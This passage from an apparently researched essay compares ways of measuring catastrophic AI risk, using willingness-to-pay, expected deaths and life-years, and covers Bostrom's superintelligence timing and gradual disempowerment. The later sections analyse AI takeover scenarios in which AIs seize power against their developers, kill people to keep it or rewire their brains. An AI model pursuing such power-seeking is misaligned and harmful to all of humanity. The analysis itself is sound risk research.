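The 6.93 reflects ten years of spending at this effectiveness. The 4.23 is 6.93 times the removable risk (0.5%) times the value of life (about 122 years of consumption). The value of life is 122 years instead of 180 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and the model discounts slightly. The left side grows with $s$ because each further dollar removes less risk than the last. The right side shrinks because people who have already given up a lot of consumption mind further losses more. At $s$ = 15.8% both sides are about 3.0,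 so the model's answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

The term $(1-s)^2$ lowers the dollar value of a life as people become poorer, which the naive product does not do. Without it, the answer would be about 21%. The model therefore keeps willingness to pay within the limit set by wealth. Because it considers a risk of only 1%, it also avoids the range where the amount people would pay to avoid a risk differs greatly from the amount they would accept to bear it.

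Halving the risk to 0.5% lowers the best amount to spend to 8.3% of GDP. Halving the VSL to $5 million has the same effect, since the equation uses only the product of the two. With a risk of 0.1%, the right-hand side starts at 0.42, below the left-hand side's starting value of 1, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations and was zero in a third of them. Leigh's lecture mistakenly describes this average, "above 8 per cent", as Jones's baseline.

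For comparison, Jones notes that Americans, facing a mortality risk of about 0.3% from COVID-19, gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 through lower economic activity. This shows that spending on this scale is possible, though Jones accepts there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Jones uses a similar value for a life to Shulman and Thornley, but Jones's optimal budget is 15.8% of US GDP, around $4.5 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package costs $40 billion a year. The gap is partly because Jones looks for the best possible budget and Shulman and Thornley test a specific list of measures. They also make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, nearly $3 trillion, lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points for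 $400 billion, which is over twenty times as much per dollar, although for a wider set of dangers. Nobody has good evidence on how much spending would reduce the risk from AI, and this matters more than whether a life is worth $7 million or $12 million.

### Several catastrophes at once

The price of avoiding one catastrophe can mislead even if it is correct, because the same people have to pay to avoid all the others. If averting an AI catastrophe, a pandemic and a nuclear war were each worth 40% of everyone's consumption, nobody could pay for all three. Pindyck and Martin show that deaths make this problem worse. For a relative risk aversion of 2 (the assumption behind the table of payments above), an event that kills 5% of people is as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% cut. Martin and Pindyck (2019) later estimated in *Welfare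 Costs of Catastrophes* that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption, and paying that much would leave less for avoiding other catastrophes.

This matters when comparing AI developers. Suppose ten developers each create an independent 1% chance of extinction. Priced separately, removing each risk is worth $98,000 per person in the table, or $980,000 per person for all ten. The combined risk is 9.6%, and removing it all at once is worth only about $600,000. Compensation instead rises, from $1.1 million for the ten separate risks to $4.3 million for the combined one. Expected deaths have this problem to a lesser degree. Adding up the ten 1% risks gives 820 million expected deaths, while the combined risk gives 784 million.

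Pindyck and Martin's method also shows how poorly the VSL measures the loss when everyone dies. Estimates of relative risk aversion run from about 2 to 5. At 4, their formula makes the death of everyone alive equivalent to a 64% cut in consumption. An average American would still have about $20,000 a year after such a cut, which is more than the world's current output per person. Hardly anyone would regard that as comparable to the death of everybody. The formula isn't faulty for small risks, but it bases its value for death on what people pay to avoid such risks, and those payments don't measure how much would be lost if everyone died.

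### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The calculations so far have assumed that the size of the worst loss is known, even if its probability isn't. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers what happens when nobody can put a limit on that loss. It examines how much consumption people would give up today to be sure of one extra unit in the future. With a relative risk aversion of 2, that amount is proportional to the average of $1/C^2$, where $C$ is future consumption as a fraction of today's. The extra unit is worth 4 times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

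If the logarithm of $C$ follows a bell curve of known width, terrible outcomes are rare enough that the average value of an extra unit of $C$ is finite. But people have to estimate the width from limited data, and that uncertainty fattens the curve's tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, measured by the drop in the logarithm of $C$, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that size. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average is infinite for any finite amount of data.

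Taken literally, this means people should give up almost anything for a little more security, and no society behaves like that. Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, which caps the loss. The floor depends on a number similar to the VSL, and Weitzman describes this number as something like "the value of statistical civilization". If the number is 100 times a year's consumption per person, which is about what studies of ordinary deaths imply, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%.

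Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% makes an extra unit in the worst case 100 times as valuable. On a logarithmic scale, the fall to 0.1% is one and a half times as large as the fall to 1%. If the probability of a disaster declines with the cube of its size on this scale, the deeper fall is 8/27 as likely. By this rough calculation, the worst case contributes about 30 times as much to the average (100 × 8/27) as it did with the 1% floor. Any estimate with such tails therefore depends mostly on the cap, and Weitzman admits that we are highly unsure how large the cap should be.

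Jones avoids infinities by valuing extinction at $10 million per living person, which caps the loss. Adding the welfare of one future generation, as numerous as people today, raises that cap. The value at stake triples, and the best spending share rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting deaths among people now alive requires no judgement about where to set the cap, since at most 8.2 billion of them can die.

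### From a safety measure to a headline total

The defence of the VSL works well for Shulman and Thornley's purpose. A safety measure that cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point or less has a meaningful price in money if the remaining risk is also small. If people still faced a 50% chance of dying, the dead-anyway effect would double what they would pay for the same cut, leaving aside what they had already spent.

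A developer's headline figure is different, because it values the whole of the risk that the developer creates instead of a change in it. For small risks this makes no difference, as removing the whole risk is itself a small change. For large ones it does:

| Chance of extinction in a year | Expected monetized harm | Per person | Share of yearly world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $82 billion | $10 | 0.07% |
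| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | $100,000 | 700% |

The $10 in the first row is an ordinary payment. People in rich countries can afford the $1,000 in the next row, but many people in the poorest countries earn less than that in a year, so it no longer represents what the world's population would pay. No one could pay the $820 trillion in the last row or would accept it as compensation. It is a different kind of quantity from $820 million of stolen funds, although calling it expected harm "in dollars" suggests that the two are alike.

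Even a tiny probability of extinction can dominate a dollar total. At 1 in 100,000 a year, extinction adds $820 billion, more than GovAI's $500 billion estimate for the cost of all cybercrime worldwide. Expected deaths have a similar weakness, since the same probability adds 82,000 deaths a year, nearly seven times the 12,000 that Righetti attributes to AI-enabled bioterrorism. But the probability is the only disputable input to the death figure, while the dollar figure also depends on a value per death that economists measured for risks nothing like extinction.

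## Counting mass death and extinction in lives and life-years

Stating harm in deaths avoids putting a price on extinction, but it also caps the harm of any catastrophe at 8.2 billion deaths, one for each person now alive. A disaster that kills 99% of people causes about 8.12 billion deaths, and extinction causes only 1% more. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction therefore has almost the same expected deaths as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that leaves 82 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

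### Whether the last 1% matters most

The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed with this way of counting. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes how he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these outcomes and extinction the worst. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and 99% dead, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was larger. The survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, and humanity might then have a very long future, which extinction would rule out.

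Measured in deaths, the first step is about a hundred times larger than the second (8.12 billion against 82 million). For Parfit to be right, the lost future must be as bad as at least another 8 billion deaths. This condition is easy to meet if future lives count for much. Schubert and colleagues cite philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Even if each missing life mattered only a ten-thousandth as much as a death, losing them all would be as bad as a trillion deaths.

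People who hold a person-affecting view give missing lives little or no weight. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, describes it as the view that making happy people has zero value, or at least far less value than making people happy. On this view, nobody suffers from never having existed, so extinction is bad because of the people it kills, and a gap of 1% between the two wars is about right.

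One problem with counting only people alive today is that a bomb with a 1,000-year timer would then do no harm. Lewis notes that other versions of the view count whoever will exist anyway, which makes the bomb harmful. But Carl Shulman replied that small changes now alter which people are conceived later, so such a view would have to be based on the size of future populations rather than on particular people, which moves it some way back towards Parfit's position.

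A death count includes anyone alive when the disaster happens and gives zero weight to everyone who would have been born later, so it is not neutral about future generations.

### What lay people judge

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction but replaced the 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible, and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. The table gives the share of them who chose the second difference, and so judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

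| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

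The samples had 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US, 196 students, and 71 people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. In the UK and US public samples, every difference from the basic version was statistically significant, except for the sterility version in the US.

In the basic version, most people's answers agreed with a death count, since the first step adds four times as many deaths as the second. But this is fairly weak support for using one. A short reminder that extinction would end humanity's future roughly doubled the share who disagreed. The question also didn't ask how much worse the first step was. A death count implies that the last 20% of deaths are a quarter as bad as the first 80%, but someone who thought them almost as bad would have given the same answer.

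More recent surveys suggest that people do care about things a death count leaves out. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

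Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which included an example of an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. The training did not make them give extinction a higher priority. So people may not accept a ranking by expected harm even after someone explains the method, and this problem applies whether harm is measured in deaths, money or any other unit.

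### Ten thousand deaths at once

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. If their risks are independent, around 10 of them will die, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If the only risk is that a dam above them all fails, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases.

Economists call a preference for the first case catastrophe aversion. More precisely, it is a preference for less spread in the number of deaths when the average stays the same. One simple way to include it in an estimate is to raise the number of deaths in each event, n, to a power:

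$$\text{harm of an event} = n^{a}$$

With a = 1, this is an ordinary death count. With a = 1.2, a disaster that kills 10,000 people has a harm of about 63,000, compared with 10,000 for the same number of separate deaths, so each death in the disaster counts about six times as much as a death on its own.

The public may not want this kind of weighting, though people often assume it does. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews research on attitudes to risks that affect many people and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. It also explains why catastrophe aversion may conflict with fairness and with concern for others.

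An extreme case shows how catastrophe aversion conflicts with fairness. Killing ten named people for certain has no spread, because exactly ten people die. Giving 10,000 people an independent 1 in 1,000 risk also causes ten expected deaths, but 6 might die, or 15. A consistently catastrophe-averse government would have to prefer killing the ten named people, and hardly anyone would agree with it. Concern for others can also count against catastrophe aversion, because fewer people are left to grieve when a whole family dies together than when the same number of deaths falls on many families.

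Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can also mean that more people die. Suppose a budget can prevent either 10 expected deaths from a dam failure or 50 from separate accidents. If each dam death is weighted by six, the 10 deaths count as 60, and the government spends the budget on the dam. On average, 40 more people die than if it had used unweighted expected deaths. For each person at risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying is the same whether or not the neighbours would die too.

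Large disasters cause further harm, which is the best reason for treating them differently. An epidemic may fill the hospitals, so that people die of treatable injuries, or cut off food supplies. But a modeller can include those deaths directly. If 100 million people die of a disease and 50 million die of the resulting famine, the count should be 150 million. Applying a multiplier to that total would count the famine twice.

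Catastrophe aversion doesn't solve the problem of the last 1% either. With a = 1.2, each death in an extinction counts nearly a hundred times as much as a separate death, but the extinction is only 1.2% worse than an event that kills 99% of people. Weighting the number of deaths differently can't account for Parfit's argument, which is about what happens after the deaths.

### How rare outcomes dominate the average

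Plain expected deaths already give a lot of weight to even a small chance of extinction. Here is a 1 in 100,000 chance in an invented estimate for an AI system with two other dangers:

| Outcome | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 1 in 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Extinction | 1 in 100,000 | 8.2 billion | 82,000 |

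Extinction makes up 99% of the 83,050 total. Halving the chance of an epidemic would be a real achievement for the developer, but it would reduce the total by only 0.6%.

The extinction probability also has less evidence behind it than any other input. Suppose three experts put it at 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Those estimates give 8,200, 82,000 and 820,000 expected deaths, an average of about 303,000. The most pessimistic expert accounts for 90% of that average. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that it depends mainly on one person's opinion, or that the system's other dangers come to 1,050 expected deaths a year.

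### Expected deaths from a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 by what is now the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of the larger attempts to improve on a few experts' guesses. Over 200 people, including superforecasters and specialists, spent four months on their forecasts. The post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* multiplies the superforecasters' probabilities by projected populations to get expected deaths:

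| Event by 2100 | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 22 million |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 39 million |
| Any cause kills more than 10% within five years | 9.05% | 94 million |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 104 million |

The post is a personal take, and its author had not checked the calculations, but the multiplication is correct. With a projected population of about 10.35 billion, a 1% chance of extinction equals 103.5 million expected deaths.

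The figures for catastrophes are lower bounds, because the post assumes that exactly 10% of people die. As a result, extinction seems to cause more expected deaths than catastrophes in the first two rows, even though an extinction within five years is also a catastrophe.

A rough correction is to split the 2.13% into a 0.38% chance that everyone dies and a 1.75% chance that 10% die. That gives 39 million plus 18 million, or 57 million expected deaths from AI by 2100. This is still a lower bound, because some catastrophes short of extinction would kill far more than 10% of people. The specialists forecast a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, which by the same calculation gives about 400 million expected deaths, seven times as many. None of these totals includes people who would never be born.

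### Life-years for people now alive

Counting life-years lost, the main part of a DALY, instead of deaths gives more weight to the young but changes little for extinction. A disaster that kills everyone causes the loss of only 1% more life-years than one that kills a random 99%, unless the count includes people not yet born. Counting life-years matters more in comparisons with ordinary diseases. In Lewis's estimate, the average person killed by extinction loses 32.5 years, while someone who dies at 80 loses about 9.

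Lewis wanted to know whether preventing extinction is worth the money on a person-affecting view, and estimated the cost of a life-year from these figures:

1. The world has 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would cost about 247 billion life-years.
2. The chance of extinction is 1% this century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year.
3. Spending $1 billion in a year lowers that year's risk by about 1% of its value, which comes to around 1.3 in a million in Lewis's model.
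4. In expectation, that saves around 330,000 life-years.

Lewis used probability distributions for the uncertain inputs, so the figures don't multiply out exactly. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis's mean cost is $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher partly because the cost per life-year is very large in simulations where the money saves few life-years.

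Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk costs more per life-year than the best global health programmes but less than much of the healthcare that rich countries buy. The US health department's figures give an undiscounted value of $346,000 per life-year. Scaled down to average world income, that is about $60,000, over six times Lewis's mean cost. As with Shulman and Thornley's package, the weakest input is the estimate of how much the money reduces the risk, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the cost per life-year tenfold.

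Lewis borrowed that assumption from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who studied existential risk from biotechnology. In a passage that Elizabeth Barnes quoted in reply to Lewis, they put the cost per life-year at $1,300 to $52,000 with a 5% discount rate, and at $770 to $30,000 with a 1% rate. Whether to count distant generations affects the result far more than which of these rates is used. Switching between the rates changes the cost by less than a factor of two, while discounting at either rate effectively removes distant generations from the sum and cuts the benefits by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

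### Counting the benefits in the same unit

Expected harm leaves out the lives AI might save, for example by speeding up medical research. Deaths are an awkward unit for measuring this benefit because everyone dies once. A treatment that doubled everyone's lifespan would postpone deaths without reducing their eventual number. Counting life-years captures the gain, but subtracting it from the harm can make very large risks of extinction look acceptable.

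In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits. In a simple version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, and this value rises as people get richer. In this version, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss, 1% of ten years' consumption, then equals the 10% gain.

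How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached one in three. With a relative risk aversion of 2, satisfaction has an upper limit however rich people become, and society should stop after four and a half years, when the chance of extinction has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all in either case.

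In a second model, the risk comes once, at the start, and AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
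| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small extinction risk, but living longer justifies a risk of more than one in four. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. A short calculation accounts for most of the effect. Jones discounts the future at an effective 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years per person. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% chance of extinction brings the expected value back down to 50.

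Including future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI benefits them. If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, future generations benefit too, and with less discounting Jones's limit rises above 90%. The limit is this high partly because births are assumed to continue at the same rate, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

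Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses life-years more directly, and counts only people alive now. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever:

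$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 97.1\%$$

The 97.1% limit depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If people gain only 20 years, the limit falls to 33.3%. Keeping the 1,400 years but discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit to roughly 44%, because in a model with constant death rates, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 discounted years and 40 are worth about 18.

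Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models delaying launch while safety research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is about eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years. Bostrom summarizes the more detailed models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the capability quickly, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

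### Objections to trading extinction against longer lives

Bostrom's short delays depend partly on a death rate that is too high for the near future. The model treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the population a year. In the undiscounted model, waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as safety research lowers the extinction risk by more than the share of people who die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, research removes about 2 percentage points in the first year. That barely offsets deaths at 2.5%, but it is well over twice the deaths at 0.76%. With the lower rate, the same model's best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if the rate rises as people now alive get older.

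Both Jones and Bostrom treat a given chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of that share of humanity. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A 30% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 2.5 billion people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Few people would accept that bargain, and Parfit's argument implies that the gamble is even worse, because it could end humanity's future. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the gamble and the certain deaths alike, and that this could justify more caution. Jones also notes that the model leaves out safety investments, and that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk can fall no further.

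Readers of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong objected most to its leaving out future generations. The user habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is only one part of a larger moral picture, and that governments spend far more on living people than on distant generations. Another participant cited the survey by Schubert and colleagues as evidence that the public isn't much concerned about the far future. Answers to the survey's basic question support this, but they changed a lot when respondents were reminded to consider long-term consequences.

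People alive today also want things that life expectancy doesn't measure. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, gave the examples of happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch. His answer addresses concern for living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to continue.

Haggstrom adds in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The omission stands out because Bostrom's paper uses a surgery analogy, and a patient can refuse a risky operation. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can analyse the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice.

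Subtracting benefits from harms also creates a practical problem for published risk estimates. With Bostrom's figures, a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone has an expected gain of about 8.9 trillion life-years, nearly all of it from the speculative 1,400-year lifespan. Its developer could report that gain as negative expected harm. Reporting harms and benefits separately at least lets readers see the 20% chance of killing everyone.

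Another reader objected that Bostrom compares long lives with death but ignores the possibility that powerful people use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In an unadjusted count of life-years, 1,400 years of servitude would be an enormous benefit.

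## Permanent human disempowerment without mass death

Permanent disempowerment is an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not people die. Lifelong servitude is an extreme case. If nobody dies, the harm can be measured as zero in every unit discussed so far.

### What it means to lose control for good

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape. These futures are a world without people (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), and a world where civilization survives, but permanently in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

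Disempowerment without mass death could be a dystopia of this kind, but it doesn't have to be. If AI systems governed competently and kindly, people would have no control but quite pleasant lives. Whether that is a catastrophe depends partly on whether a catastrophe is defined by lost potential or by lost expected value, a choice Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If humanity could have built a wonderful civilization but would probably have wasted the chance, losing control destroys a lot of potential but rather little expected value.

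*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route to permanent disempowerment that doesn't require AI systems to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour. If AI does most of the work, much less of that money will reach workers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil. Redistribution helps with the loss of wages but gives governments even less reason to listen, because citizens then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them.

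Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich, and may get richer, while AI systems make most of the decisions and use most of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Many could die, and humans could plausibly go extinct. A death count would include the deaths from absolute disempowerment, but perhaps only long after people had lost control.

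Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds such scenarios implausibly smooth because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that opposes it. People might organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and suggest that AI-run security forces could predict unrest and stop it early. If Jedlička is right, a bloodless loss of control is less likely and a death count would capture part of the harm, but it would be a poor measure of what the survivors had lost.

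### How the harm comes out as zero

Suppose world output triples from $117 trillion to $351 trillion a year, while the share people control falls to 40%. People then have about $140 trillion, a fifth more than before. The economic damage is negative, and there are no deaths or injuries to monetize.

DALYs look more promising because they include harms to the living, but they need a disability weight, and the existing weights are for health conditions such as blindness or depression. None exists for living under rulers whom nobody can remove. For 8.2 billion people, each 0.01 of weight would add 82 million DALYs a year, so the result would depend on a made-up number.

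Estimates for individual developers could also all omit the gradual scenario. In that scenario, each AI system may do exactly what its users ask, while competition between companies and states pushes people out of one role after another. No single developer causes the outcome, and it doesn't happen in a single incident or on a particular date. Each developer could therefore leave it out of its own yearly estimate with some justification.

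### Deaths in an AI takeover

A sudden takeover is only slightly easier to express in deaths. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of the people now alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

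A takeover here means that AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. The definition excludes power that AIs acquire through deals they make with humans and largely honour. The estimate therefore doesn't cover much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people gradually hand over power because they benefit from doing so.

Greenblatt thinks that AIs with all the power and no concern for people would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a tiny motive might be enough for them to do it. The AIs might care slightly about people because of their training, or other beings who care (such as aliens) might trade with them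 for human survival. Greenblatt estimates perhaps an 85% chance of at least a small motive, and a 15–20% chance that it would not be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing each other.

The estimate combines three causes of death:

1. Industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. On average it kills around 30%.
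2. AIs may actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. This has an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
3. AIs may kill people to take power or keep it. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, this kills about 25% on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

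The 85% figure affects the estimate most. One commenter on the notes puts the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. With that figure, Greenblatt's reasoning gives nearly a 90% chance that industrial expansion kills most or all people. Nobody has evidence that could settle which figure is closer to the truth.

Estimates of deaths also depend on how death is defined. Greenblatt counts people as dead if AIs change them without their consent into someone extremely different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the takeover. The death count therefore includes some victims of disempowerment who are biologically alive. Greenblatt also counts extinction if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, a window poorly suited to estimating deaths per year.

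### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. Over all futures, with or without a takeover, Levin gives a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

Levin expects people to resist if they see the oceans about to boil. Either they would win early, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer far more. A pandemic, for example, can become much deadlier once hospitals are full. An AI able to kill billions would probably have the means to kill everyone many times over, so killing only about half of humanity would take an unusual combination of abilities and aims.

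These arguments make partial extermination look less likely, but they don't rule it out. Conquerors have often killed part of a population and ruled the rest. They usually wanted the survivors' labour, though, which AIs wouldn't need if they could do all the work better.

Levin puts expected deaths at about 89%, given a takeover. This figure seems to come from the three probabilities above. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle cases, the calculation is:

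$$\frac{29\% + 0.5 \times 8\%}{29\% + 8\%} \approx 89\%$$

The denominator leaves out the whole 63%, so the calculation assumes that no takeover is nearly bloodless. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the figure would fall to 70%. If 30 were, it would fall to 49%, almost the same as Greenblatt's. Much of the apparent disagreement about deaths could therefore be a disagreement about how often AIs could take over without killing people.

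For a 10% chance of takeover and 8.2 billion people, the views compare as follows:

| View of a takeover | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction | Expected survivors without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 820 million | 10% | 0 |
| Levin | 730 million | about 8% | 90 million |
| Greenblatt | 410 million | 2.5% | 410 million |
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0% | 820 million |

Levin's chance of extinction includes the cases where a tiny remnant survives. The chance that humanity loses control is 10% in every row, but expected deaths range from zero to 820 million. Greenblatt thinks that moving from 25% to 90% expected deaths shouldn't change most people's actions much, since the survivors would be disempowered anyway. But for a regulator that ranks risks by expected deaths, the same move makes a takeover 3.6 times as important. A developer could also reduce its expected deaths to zero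 by ensuring that a takeover would kill no one, without making a takeover any less likely.

### Surveys that join the two outcomes

Surveys of AI researchers do little to separate deaths from lost control. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They used three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. These results appear under a heading that mentions only extinction.

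A 5% answer could mean a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of other disempowerment, which is 410 million expected deaths at today's population. It could also mean a 5% chance of disempowerment in which nobody dies and no chance of extinction, which is zero expected deaths. If the outcomes included in the 5% killed half of humanity on average, the figure would be 205 million. The word "similarly" limits the question to very bad kinds of disempowerment, but doesn't specify how many people die in them.

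People often cite the joint answer as an estimate of extinction alone. The MIRI essay's 5–10% chance of human extinction comes from this survey, so it includes disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, apparently this one. It does warn that definitions of "doom" vary.

Other surveys have also used the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The mean among researchers who answered the original wording was 16.2%. Neither figure can be converted into a number of deaths. AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, held another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

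### What people would pay to keep control

Economists could try to value self-government as they value safety, by looking at what people give up for it. If people would pay 20% of their income every year to keep it, a 40-year-old with 23 discounted years left would pay 4.6 years of income in total. A VSL of $10 million is about 118 years of income. If both amounts scale with income, losing self-government is about 4% as bad as dying, and disempowering all 8.2 billion people is as bad as about 320 million deaths.

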